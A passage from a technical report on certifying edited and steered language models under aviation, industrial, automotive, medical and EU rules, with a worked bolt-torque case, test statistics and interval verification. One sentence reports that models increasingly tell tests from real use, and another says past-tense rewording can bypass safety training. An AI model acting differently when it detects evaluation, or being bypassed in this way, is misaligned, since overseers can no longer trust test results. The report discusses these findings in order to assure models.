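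EASA acknowledges that for large neural networks such bounds are often too loose unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. Until better bounds appear, it points applicants to bounds based on a separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. For example, with 10,000 independent test cases, the true error rate is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured rate, with 95% confidence, by a standard inequality. Like any statistical claim, this holds only while the inputs in operation resemble the test data.

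EASA commissioned a study of practical methods from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The resulting report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), found that some measures developers use to predict generalisation are negatively correlated with it. It also found no single method sufficient to check that a data set is complete and representative. The methods gave results for tables and images, but nothing useful for numerical representations of speech, the closest data to language in the study.

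Generalisation bounds also bring back failure probabilities, which DO-178C avoids for software. Where a safety assessment has to be quantitative, EASA expects the model's measured performance to provide a cautious estimate of how often it will fail. A neural network may therefore need a failure probability even though ordinary software on the same aircraft doesn't. EASA admits that it is difficult to convert a test set's errors per input into the failures per flight hour that the assessment needs. Consecutive camera images, for instance, are far from independent.

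#### Robustness

EASA separates small disturbances from adverse conditions. To show stability, the applicant verifies that expected fluctuations, such as sensor noise, don't disrupt the model's output anywhere in the operational design domain. Robustness tests include rare combinations of conditions, inputs from outside the domain and adversarial inputs.

EASA calls formal verification promising but notes that current methods seem limited to local evaluations, which prove properties near a particular input rather than across the whole domain.

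#### Explainability and monitoring

The applicant must identify who needs explanations of the model, why they need them and which methods will provide them. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need different explanations from pilots. During development, explanations should at least help connect inputs with outputs, detect remaining bias and support the claim that the model has no unintended behaviour. EASA's examples include pictures of what a network's filters respond to and maps of the image regions that influenced an answer. The examples come mainly from image recognition, and EASA presents them as illustrations, not settled methods.

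Explanations add to the evidence from learning assurance but do not replace it. EASA considers explainability impractical without prior confidence in the model's performance.

During operation, the system must check that its inputs are within the operational design domain and that its outputs and confidence stay within set limits. It must also record enough data for engineers to detect deviations and for investigators to reconstruct an accident. When an input falls outside the domain, other functions must keep the operation safe. EASA expects checking inputs to be fairly simple for a few sensor values and much harder for images or natural language. A program can test whether an altitude is between two limits, but no such limits separate the questions a language model can handle from those it can't.

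### What EASA requires when a certified model changes

EASA requires change control for the model, its data sets and the tools that transformed the data. It also sets out which objectives apply again after four kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Work that applies again |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | The same function at another airport | Data for the new conditions, most training and verification objectives, implementation |
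| Application | A network that detects aircraft must now detect drones | Nearly everything |
| Development environment | A newer version of the training software | Training, verification and implementation, but not data collection |
| On-board computer | A different processor | Implementation and integration, but not training |

In every case, the applicant must confirm at the end that the data are appropriate and the verification complete.

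None of these four changes is a direct edit to a few weights, so an operator who edits one fact does not get a shorter list of objectives. The closest case in Issue 02 is transfer learning, where a developer retrains an existing model for a related task and all the training and verification objectives apply. EASA also requires applicants to assess any optimisation after training that might affect behaviour, such as quantisation.

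An applicant that buys or downloads a model must also identify and deactivate the functions that the new system won't use. That is reasonable for a vision model with separate outputs for aircraft and birds. But a language model that an airline wants only for summarising maintenance reports has no separate function for writing poetry that the applicant could deactivate.

### Initial limits and the Collins case

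EASA will at first accept supervised learning only at level C or below, because operational experience is limited and some methods for the highest levels don't exist yet. It restricts unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to level D and excludes models that continue to learn in service. Applicants also may not use the architecture to lower the level of any part of the machine-learning component.

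Most current language models would have trouble qualifying even at level D. Developers usually train them to predict the next token of unlabelled text, then adjust them with reinforcement learning, which Issue 02 leaves for later guidance. EASA's roadmap includes language models, but Issue 02 does not yet cover them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has started with individual projects instead of general guidance. When a project raises a question that existing rules don't cover, the FAA and the applicant agree on acceptable evidence in a document called an issue paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, where one of the three works.

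Collins used a compact neural network to replace the computationally demanding algorithm behind a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It chose this function because the risk was low. The pilot makes the decision, so the function is at level D. Collins described the network and its operational design domain, explained how it had collected the data and trained the network, and presented test results. The FAA approved an issue paper that accepts this approach for several categories of equipment. The network still had to meet the usual requirements.

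The case shows that a regulator can accept a neural network within the existing system, but it doesn't raise most of the hard problems. The network is small and replaces an existing algorithm, so engineers can check its outputs against the algorithm's. A language model that answers pilots' questions would have no such reference.

For now, the FAA accepts only trained models that stay fixed after deployment. A new version is therefore a new design, subject to the normal rules for approved equipment. The manufacturer can make minor changes itself, but needs a new authorisation for a change so extensive that it requires an almost entirely new compliance investigation.

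The FAA has also told industry that it wants to see certain properties measured in the deployed model, including expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input, confidence of outputs, and behaviour inside and outside the operational design domain. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the emphasis on development processes in the joint standard now in preparation, and would prefer more evaluation of the finished model. The FAA's approach seems more useful for changes made after training, because a record of careful training is weak evidence about a model whose weights have since been altered.

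### Aviation rules in late 2026

The joint standard is ED-324, which the American body SAE International will publish as ARP6983. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, the first issue will cover only supervised models that don't learn in service, up to level C. A developer can't use the standard if the safety assessment demands a higher level. The committee treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. But it also equates safety in machine learning with performance above a threshold, so a "correct" model can still make errors within the accepted limit.

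After a first ballot that produced about 1,800 comments, the committee planned to publish in June 2026 but missed that date. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which tracks the European half of the committee, still listed ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

EASA has begun to turn its guidance into rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the proposal sets general standards for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September EASA had not responded to them. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general standards to individual areas of aviation. Until both are in force, Issue 02 and case-by-case agreements remain the practical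 route in Europe.

In June 2026, EASA also released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments open until 12 August. EASA (2026) announced that the draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules) and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all. Language models don't appear in the announcement or in EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still listed them among emerging technologies for discussion. It is too early to say that Europe has an accepted method for certifying a language model on board an aircraft.

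Language models may be easier to introduce as tools. In the same paper, EASA proposes that an approved organisation may not need to qualify an AI tool if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. For example, an engineer could use a language model to draft a test procedure if others check the whole procedure. The assurance then comes from the check, and the model's reliability mainly affects how much time it saves.

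### Industrial safety systems

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety functions in industry, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a range of permitted failure rates.

| Level | Chance of failure each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or continuous use |
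|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

For software, IEC 61508 recommends techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL), much as DO-178C sets objectives. Developers calculate the failure rates for these levels from random hardware failures. Answering 300 random test questions without a failure would therefore not by itself qualify an edited model for SIL 2, even though that result reaches the level's upper failure limit for a function that is rarely needed. The 2010 edition advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

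A developer who changes the software must analyse the impact, return to the earliest affected stage of development and repeat the work from there. At the lower safety integrity levels (SILs), verifying the changed and affected modules and running regression tests may be enough. For SIL 3 and SIL 4, the standard highly recommends revalidating the whole system.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers how AI fits into this scheme. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assure Class I with existing safety standards. Class II doesn't fully meet those standards, but developers can identify additional methods that make up the difference. No such methods are known for Class III. The report also classifies uses of AI, ranging from making decisions within a safety function to having no effect on safety. It offers guidance but no requirements to certify against. ISO and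 IEC intend to provide requirements in TS 22440, a three-part technical specification that was still in draft in 2025.

### Cars

ISO 26262 adapts this approach to road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (1 to 3), exposure (1 to 4) and how hard it is for people to control (1 to 3). These ratings determine the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which can be found by adding them. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. Unwanted full braking on a motorway might score 3, 4 and 3, and so require ASIL D.

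As in industry, the numerical targets apply to random hardware failures, while software must meet process and testing requirements. A change requires an impact analysis before approval, and the developer then repeats the safety work it affects.

A neural network can cause an accident without any fault in its hardware or code, for example by failing to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the car industry's standards to such failures. It covers safety requirements for AI, training data, testing and monitoring on the road. It also requires the developer to argue, with evidence, that the AI system is acceptably safe. If new data or a retrained model undermines that argument, the developer has to revise the argument before release. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a preliminary document that ISO can publish faster than a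 full standard.

### Medical devices

Medical devices have a procedure designed for models that change repeatedly. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2024), recommends three parts:

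- a description of the specific modifications that the manufacturer plans to make
- a protocol for the data, retraining, performance tests and release of each modification, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, alone and together.

Suppose the FDA has approved software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, along with a plan for changing it later. The plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain the software for a new brand of scanner if the new version detects at least as many strokes on an independent test set and raises no more false alarms. The manufacturer can release a version that meets these criteria without another submission, but must not release one that fails them. The plan can't cover a change that gives the device a new intended use.

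Of these procedures, this one best suits repeated small corrections such as model edits. The manufacturer does not need to make a new submission for each change, but must still test each one. The manufacturer must also anticipate the kind of change and its possible side effects, including how successive changes might combine.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies across sectors and places its strictest technical duties on high-risk systems. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that was measured. The system must also be resilient to errors and faults, and to attacks that manipulate its training data, its inputs or the model itself. The article sets no numerical threshold, so what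 counts as "appropriate" will depend on technical standards and the system's intended purpose.

Under the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider specified and had assessed in advance don't count as substantial, which resembles the FDA's change control plans.

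A company that makes a substantial modification to another company's high-risk system becomes the system's provider and takes over the legal duties. A hospital that edits or steers a supplier's high-risk model could acquire the supplier's obligations this way. This depends on how the change affects compliance, regardless of how many weights it alters.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. For aircraft and cars, sector regulators instead write the Act's requirements into their own rules, as NPA 2025-07 does for aviation.

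### What the rules demand

The table groups these rules under seven demands. DO-178C and Issue 02 represent aviation, and the third column combines IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

| Demand | Aviation | Industry and cars | Medical devices (FDA) and EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified requirement | Written requirements and a defined operational design domain | Safety requirements with a SIL or ASIL | Intended use or purpose, planned modifications (FDA), declared accuracy (AI Act) |
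| Traceability | From requirement to code and test; for a learned model, from source data to the data sets | From safety requirement to design and test | From each planned modification to its tests (FDA); technical documentation and logs (AI Act) |
| Verification evidence | Tests based on requirements, structural coverage from level C up, independent test data | Methods that grow stricter with the level | Tests against criteria fixed in advance (FDA); conformity assessment (AI Act) |
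| Bounded error | No rate for ordinary software; a generalisation bound for a learned model | Numerical limits for random hardware failures | Acceptance criteria for each modification (FDA); an "appropriate" level of accuracy (AI Act) |
| Robustness | Abnormal inputs; for a learned model, also rare, out-of-domain and adversarial cases | Response to faults; for AI in cars, also weaknesses that occur without a fault | Performance across patients and conditions of use (FDA); resistance to errors, faults and attacks (AI Act) |
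| Change control | Impact analysis and repetition of the affected objectives | Impact analysis and renewed verification; whole-system validation at high SILs | Approved plan or new submission (FDA); new assessment after a substantial modification (AI Act) |
| Monitoring | Checks on inputs, outputs and confidence, with recorded data | Field monitoring, with a revised safety argument for AI in cars | Monitoring after release |

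## Where does the evidence fall short of those demands?

An invented case shows what evidence an engineer could and couldn't submit for an edited and steered model. A chemical plant uses a language model as a maintenance assistant. The manufacturer of one of the plant's pumps raises the tightening torque for the cover bolts from 40 to 45 newton metres, and tightening them to the old value may cause a leak. An engineer edits the model to give the new value and adds a steering vector that makes the model more likely to admit uncertainty.

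The assistant isn't airborne software or an automatic safety function, so the strictest standards wouldn't apply to it directly. Suppose an assessor still asks for the kinds of evidence these standards share. The plant could reduce the harm from the assistant's errors by telling mechanics to check every value against the manual, but the assessor shouldn't treat that check as fully reliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that people who oversee AI systems often trust them more than they should.

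### Writing down what should change

If a mechanic asks for the torque of this pump's cover bolts, the model must answer 45 newton metres. The scope of the edit, meaning which questions should get a new answer, is harder to define. A mechanic who works in foot-pounds should now get about 33 instead of 29.5. One whose torque wrench stops at 42 newton metres should now be told to use a different wrench. But the same type of bolt on the pump's bearing housing still takes 40, as do the cover bolts on older versions of the pump. If someone asks what the torque was before the change, the right answer is still 40.

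The engineer can submit a list of questions inside the scope, consequences that should follow, and facts that must stay the same, but she has no accepted method for showing that the list is complete. The designer of a landing-gear warning has an easier task, because the program takes only a few sensor values as input and the requirement can cover every combination.

The steering requirement has to specify when the model should express doubt, because mechanics will soon ignore its warnings if it doubts everything. The engineer might require doubt when the model's answer would be wrong and a plain answer when it would be right. She can then check the answers against the manuals and measure the two kinds of error separately. But the vector pushes the model towards doubt in both cases, so reducing one kind of error will often increase the other. It may even make the model hesitate over the value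 she has just edited in, so she has to test the edit and the vector together.

### Traceability and coverage

An edit is easier to trace than most changes to a neural network. The engineer can submit the edit request, the editor's settings and the exact difference between the old and new weights. For steering, she can submit the vector and the text pairs used to compute it.

This record connects the requirement to a change in the weights, but it doesn't show that the changed weights meet it. In GPT-2 XL, for example, a ROME edit alters a matrix of about 10 million entries that the model also uses for every other subject. The individual altered weights also can't be traced back to a requirement. This could be an obstacle in the United States, where, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's roadmap implies that applicants will have to show that an AI system's decisions are traceable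 to requirements.

Structural coverage doesn't help, since a single prompt runs all of the network's code. To cover the edit scope, she could combine names for the bolts, forms of question, units and surrounding text into 1,200 prompts and run them all, but that would be complete coverage only of a set she wrote herself. One property the FAA wants to see is data completeness, meaning that the data cover the whole domain of valid inputs. An engineer can divide a range of altitudes into intervals and check that each contains data, but there is no accepted measure of how well 1,200 prompts cover the ways people ask about a bolt.

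### How many tests support a given failure rate?

The earlier calculation for 300 questions about the Space Needle works for any number $n$ of independent trials. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which the chance of no failures drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they support, with 95% confidence |
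|---|---|
| 30 | below about 10% |
| 300 | below 1% |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% |
| 300,000 | below 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 billion hours of operation (some 342,000 years for one copy) | below 1 per billion hours |

If one of the trials fails, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and with two failures to about $6.3/n$. A test that allows no failures can also reject good models. If the torque edit really failed on 0.5% of questions, it would meet a 1% requirement, but it would get through 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. The engineer can improve those odds by running more trials and allowing a few failures.

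In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered an aviation system with a permitted failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter per hour than the last row of the table. A system that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. Observing that failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate.

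Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which combine the test results with the assessor's prior belief. For an assessor who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance of a further period $t$ without failure, after a period $t_0$ without one, is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

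If the assistant has answered 300 questions correctly, the assessor should expect an even chance that it will answer the next 300 correctly. To expect an even chance of a system running for a billion hours without failure, the assessor needs a billion hours of failure-free testing. A shorter test is enough only if the assessor already had strong reasons to believe the system was reliable.

#### Can an editor's past record supply those grounds?

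An editor's unbroken record of success is useful evidence, but it leaves some doubt about the next edit. Littlewood and Strigini analyse the same kind of record for a software development method. If the method has succeeded in all $n$ previous projects, and the assessor began with no view of its success rate, the expected probability of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. By the same formula, the figure after 50 successful edits is 51/52, or about 98%, which leaves about a 2% chance that the next edit doesn't meet its requirement at all.

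The formula also applies only if the next edit resembles the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers have no convincing measure of similarity between software projects. There is no such measure for edits either. A record of changing the birthplaces of well-known people may be a poor guide to changing a torque value for an obscure pump.

#### Can a second model reduce the failure rate?

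Suppose the plant edits two different models and accepts a torque value only when they agree. If each model fails on 1% of questions and their failures are independent, both fail on only 1 question in 10,000. But if they fail on the same questions, both fail on 1% of them all.

Experience with ordinary software gives little reason to assume that the two assistants fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independent programs would have. The two assistants may well have learned the old torque from the same manual, so 40 is the wrong answer both are most likely to give. The engineer would have to test the pair on 30,000 questions to establish a joint failure rate below 1 in 10,000 without assuming independence.

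### Where should the questions come from?

The 3/n rule applies only if the trials are independent samples from the assistant's real use. Asking the same question 300 times counts as one trial if the settings always produce the same answer. Three hundred rewordings by one colleague are better, but they all reflect that colleague's habits.

Suppose the edited model always answers correctly when a mechanic asks only for the torque, but gives the old value half the time when the prompt includes a page from the old manual. If one in five real questions includes such a page, the true failure rate is 10%. A test of 300 questions without the page would find no failures and appear to show that the rate is below 1%. This concern is realistic because, in Cao and colleagues' experiments, most of ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL failed when the prompt confidently restated the old fact.

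Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a product in a particular environment and can't be converted into a figure for another environment. If the engineer tests at her own plant, the result won't automatically hold at a sister plant where mechanics photograph manual pages or write in Polish.

Real questions may also be scarce. If mechanics ask about this bolt 50 times a year, she'd need six years of logs to collect 300 examples. She could reuse logged questions about other bolts, substituting this one's name, but she'd have to assume that mechanics ask about all bolts in the same way.

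Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling tests from real use, so test prompts should look like ordinary ones and pass through the same software. They also cite a medical study in which models that scored well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers among over 300,000 real interactions.

#### Who decides whether an answer is right?

Running the tests is the easy part. Butler and Finelli observe that testing is more practical when a system receives inputs rarely and engineers can test it much faster than it operates. If a system receives one input an hour and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to their $10^{-9}$ target would take about 32 years instead of 1.14 million. The assistant resembles such a system, and a plant could run 300,000 prompts through several copies of it in a short time.

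The answers also have to be judged. At two minutes each, a person would need 10,000 hours, more than five working years, to judge 300,000 answers. A program can look for the number 45, but it may misjudge "40, or 45 if you have the new gasket". A language model can judge such sentences but will make some mistakes. If the judge overlooks half of all wrong answers, a test with no detected failures supports a limit of only $6/n$. If nobody knows how many it overlooks, the test supports no limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) made the same point about conventional software when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the main doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the rule for judging outputs could be trusted.

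### Robustness to rewording

The engineer can report how often the answer stays at 45 when she changes the wording, the units or the surrounding text. But the FAA's sensitivity measure requires a definition of a small change in the input. While that might be half a degree for a temperature sensor, there is no accepted unit of change for a sentence. Adding the single word "not" reverses the meaning, and a complete rewording may preserve it.

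She also needs to test the model against deliberate attempts to make it fail, which random sampling doesn't cover. If one wording in a million produces the old value, 300,000 random trials will probably miss it, but someone who searches for it may find it quickly. Bengio and colleagues mention that putting a harmful request into the past tense can bypass a model's safety training. A mechanic has no reason to attack the torque edit, so the plant may be at greater risk from a misleading document in its retrieval system, which could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

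Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists can't yet provide robust, quantifiable assurances that AI systems will avoid specific harmful behaviours or consistently answer correctly. They contrast this with mature safety-critical industries. The 3/n rule is consistent with their conclusion because its limit holds only for the kind of questions sampled.

### Showing that nothing else moved

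Suppose the plant's manuals contain 2,000 other torque values. The engineer can ask the model for each one before and after the edit. If no answer changes, that is strong evidence, because it covers the facts the edit was most likely to disturb, though only in the wording she used.

For everything else, she needs a sample. She can run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 logged questions, with random choices in text generation switched off. If no answer changes, she can be 95% confident that the edit affects fewer than 0.1% of such questions. This comparison takes little work because nobody has to judge which answers are right. However, if mechanics ask 200,000 questions a year, 0.1% would still allow up to 200 changed answers.

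Steering makes the comparison harder, since the vector is supposed to change how the model answers. Many of the 3,000 answers will differ, and someone will have to decide which differences are harmless. Ong and colleagues found that steering one model towards disclosing uncertainty also made it less thorough. In a maintenance assistant, this could mean a missing step in a procedure. Ordinary benchmarks may not reveal such changes. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models.

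#### Why the next edit reopens the evidence

A month later, the engineer edits the model again to change the oil grade it gives for a compressor. Her 300 torque trials tested a version of the model that no longer exists. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem with software repairs. There is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and the only way to gain confidence in a repair seems to be to run the program for a long time without a failure. They report that some large systems eventually reach a point where another repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

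She can keep the old evidence if she can bound the effect of the new edit. If the torque answer was wrong on at most 1% of questions, and the new edit changes it on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of them, it is now wrong on at most $1\%+\varepsilon$. The comparison between versions estimates $\varepsilon$.

But she has to make this comparison on questions about the bolts. If only 50 of the 200,000 questions a year are about them, or 0.025%, every torque answer could have gone wrong even though fewer than 0.1% of all answers changed. Each earlier edit also needs its own set of questions, so after 500 edits with 300 questions each, a new edit would require 150,000 comparisons. A computer can do that overnight, but someone must first have collected the questions.

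It is also better to compare the newest model with the version that passed the full test than with its immediate predecessor. Ten successive comparisons, each with a limit of 0.1%, would allow a total change of 1%, and each would add another chance of error.

The same applies to fine-tuning, quantisation and changes to the serving software.

#### Monitoring

The plant can log every answer and check those about the cover bolts for the value 45, which would catch a return to 40 or a change to any other value. But a program that could recognise every question about these bolts could also look up the answer in a table, so the plant wouldn't need the edit. If the program recognises only some of the questions, the answers to the rest go unchecked. Monitoring the steering is harder still, because the log alone doesn't show whether a confident answer is right.

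### A fair comparison with conventional software

Suppose the edited model gives the wrong torque on 3% of questions. For a function that is rarely needed, that rate falls numerically within SIL 1, the lowest level in IEC 61508. Thirty correct answers in a row would support a claim that the error rate is below 10%, the upper limit for that level.

The edit still wouldn't qualify, because those rates are for random hardware failures and it wouldn't meet the standard's separate requirements for software. A valve that sticks at random on 3% of demands may work when the operator tries again, but an edited model that answers 40 to a certain wording will probably give that answer to every mechanic who uses it, in every copy of the model.

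Testing can't demonstrate very low failure rates for conventional software either. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but its guidance also says that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini criticised aviation's rules for requiring a very low failure probability while accepting a certification method that couldn't establish it. In 2011 they found it astonishing that users of IEC 61508 still hadn't agreed on what following the practices for a given SIL shows about a system's dependability.

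An assessor who rejected the torque edit only because nobody can show a failure rate of one in a billion would therefore be applying a double standard. The more important difference is that good practice can establish more about a simple program than about a language model. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development and proof mainly support the claim that a program may contain no faults at all, which they call evidence for the probability of perfection. This is a realistic hope for a short program that closes a valve, but nobody could reasonably claim it for a large language model, edited or not. The engineer has to rely on measured failure rates instead, and testing can establish only modest levels of reliability.

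Some industries avoid the problem by demanding less of software. Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British nuclear guidance under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software had a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 per demand, so they also needed separate safety mechanisms. The plant could likewise make sure that a wrong torque answer can't cause a leak on its own, for example by having a second person check the bolts against the printed manual.

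### A verification protocol

Current research supports the following sequence of tests for the torque case. Each step comes from published experiments or existing assurance practice, but no standard combines them.

| Step | In the torque case | What lacks an accepted method |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the scope before editing | List the questions that should change, the consequences and the values that must stay at 40 | Showing that the list is complete |
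| Test the original model | Record its answers to all the test questions | Nothing substantial |
| Generate whole answers freely | Use logged questions in the assistant's real format | Judging free text with a known error rate |
| Ask negated and true/false questions | "Is it true that the cover bolts take 40 newton metres?" | Choosing which forms to include, and a pass mark |
| Ask multi-hop questions | "My wrench stops at 42. Can I use it on the cover?" | Finding all the consequences |
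| Search for the old fact | Offer 40 as an option, include the old manual page, try to recover the old value from the weights | Deciding when the search has gone far enough |
| Test the steering separately for each kind of error | Use questions the model gets right and questions it gets wrong, and count those on which steering has the opposite effect | Predicting which inputs will go the wrong way |
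| Run regression tests | Ask for all 2,000 other torque values, then use logged questions and tests of general ability and safety | Identifying the other facts most at risk, and setting an acceptable loss |
| Retest after every change | Compare the new version with the last fully tested one | An impact analysis that shows which tests can be skipped |

The engineer should set pass marks before she sees any results and reserve one set of questions for the final test. If she tries many versions, one may pass by luck. Suppose she tries 20 combinations of editor setting and steering strength, each of which fails on 2% of questions, and tests each on a separate set of 150 questions. Any one combination has only a 5% chance of passing without a failure, but there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If she then reports only the successful test, the 3/n rule will give a misleading limit.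 A final test on new questions avoids this problem. If the model fails that test, she needs another new set before she tries again.

The assessor also has no accepted way to combine the results into a single degree of confidence. She might see 300 correct answers, a few failures on negated questions and an unsuccessful search for the old value. Littlewood and Strigini found that arguments for very reliable software usually combined such evidence informally and often unconvincingly. Bayesian statistics could combine it in principle, but the assessor would first have to quantify how strongly the results depend on one another, and nobody has measured that for edited or steered models.

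## Can an edit or a steered behaviour be proved correct?

Unlike testing, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. Researchers have proved properties of edited networks, but only for sets of inputs they could define exactly, such as a list of sentences or all small changes to an image. The set of all questions about the cover bolts has no such exact definition.

### Proving a property with intervals

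Formal verification of a neural network usually works with ranges of values instead of single inputs. Suppose a tiny network takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and chooses between the answers 45 and 40. It first computes

$$h_1=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

where ReLU, a common activation function, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The score for 45 is $h_1+h_2$ and the score for 40 is $h_1-h_2$. For the input $(0.5,0.2)$ the scores are 1.0 and 0.4, so the network answers 45.

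To prove that small changes to the input can't alter this answer, a verifier carries the lowest and highest possible values through each step:

| Quantity | Inputs change by up to 0.05 | Inputs change by up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| $x_2$ | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| $h_1$ | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| $h_2$ | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| Score for 45 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
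| Score for 40 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.0 to 0.8 |
| Proved? | Yes, 0.8 is above 0.6 | No, 0.6 is below 0.8 |

The proof succeeds if the lowest score for the right answer is above the highest score for every other answer. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses this test for image classifiers, but compares the right answer only with the most dangerous wrong one, such as "60 km/h limit" for a stop sign. For the pump, that would mean proving only that 45 scores higher than 40.

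The answer stays the same under changes of 0.1, even though the proof fails. Both hidden values stay positive, so the scores equal $2x_1$ and $2x_2$, and $x_1$ remains the larger. The answer is safe for changes of up to 0.15, but interval bounds prove this only below 0.075, because they treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as unrelated and so include combinations that never occur.

Complete verification avoids this error by treating the on and off states of each undecided ReLU as separate cases. With 50 undecided ReLUs, there could be $2^{50}$ cases, about a million billion. Linear relaxation is a compromise that tracks how each value depends on the input and encloses each undecided ReLU between straight lines. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that even the tightest relaxation of single neurons typically proves safety for changes 1.5 to 5 times smaller than complete verification does.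 *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) extends relaxation to many activation functions without designing the lines for each by hand, and verifies up to 7.8 times more properties than earlier methods.

### Why the bounds loosen in language models

The error compounds with depth. If a network repeats the sum-and-difference step above for 20 layers and every value stays positive, the range of the scores grows by a factor of about 1,000, but interval arithmetic gives a factor of about a million. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) includes a proof that the error in the final bounds is exponential in the error introduced at each node, so tighter bounds in early layers help most.

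Attention involves products of uncertain quantities. Suppose an attention head averages two values, both 10, using weights computed from two attention scores that each lie between −1 and 1. The result must be 10 because the weights add up to 1. A verifier that bounds each weight separately, without using this constraint, gives a range of 0.12 to 0.88 for each weight and therefore 2.4 to 17.6 for the result.

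Generated text is also harder to verify because each token becomes part of the next input. If the bounds leave two possible tokens at each of 20 steps, the verifier has to check about a million continuations, so most proofs cover a single output, such as a class label.

### Repairing a network to meet a specification

Provable repair produces an edit together with a proof that it is correct. The method in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) finds the smallest change to one layer that makes a network satisfy a specification, or proves that no change to that layer can.

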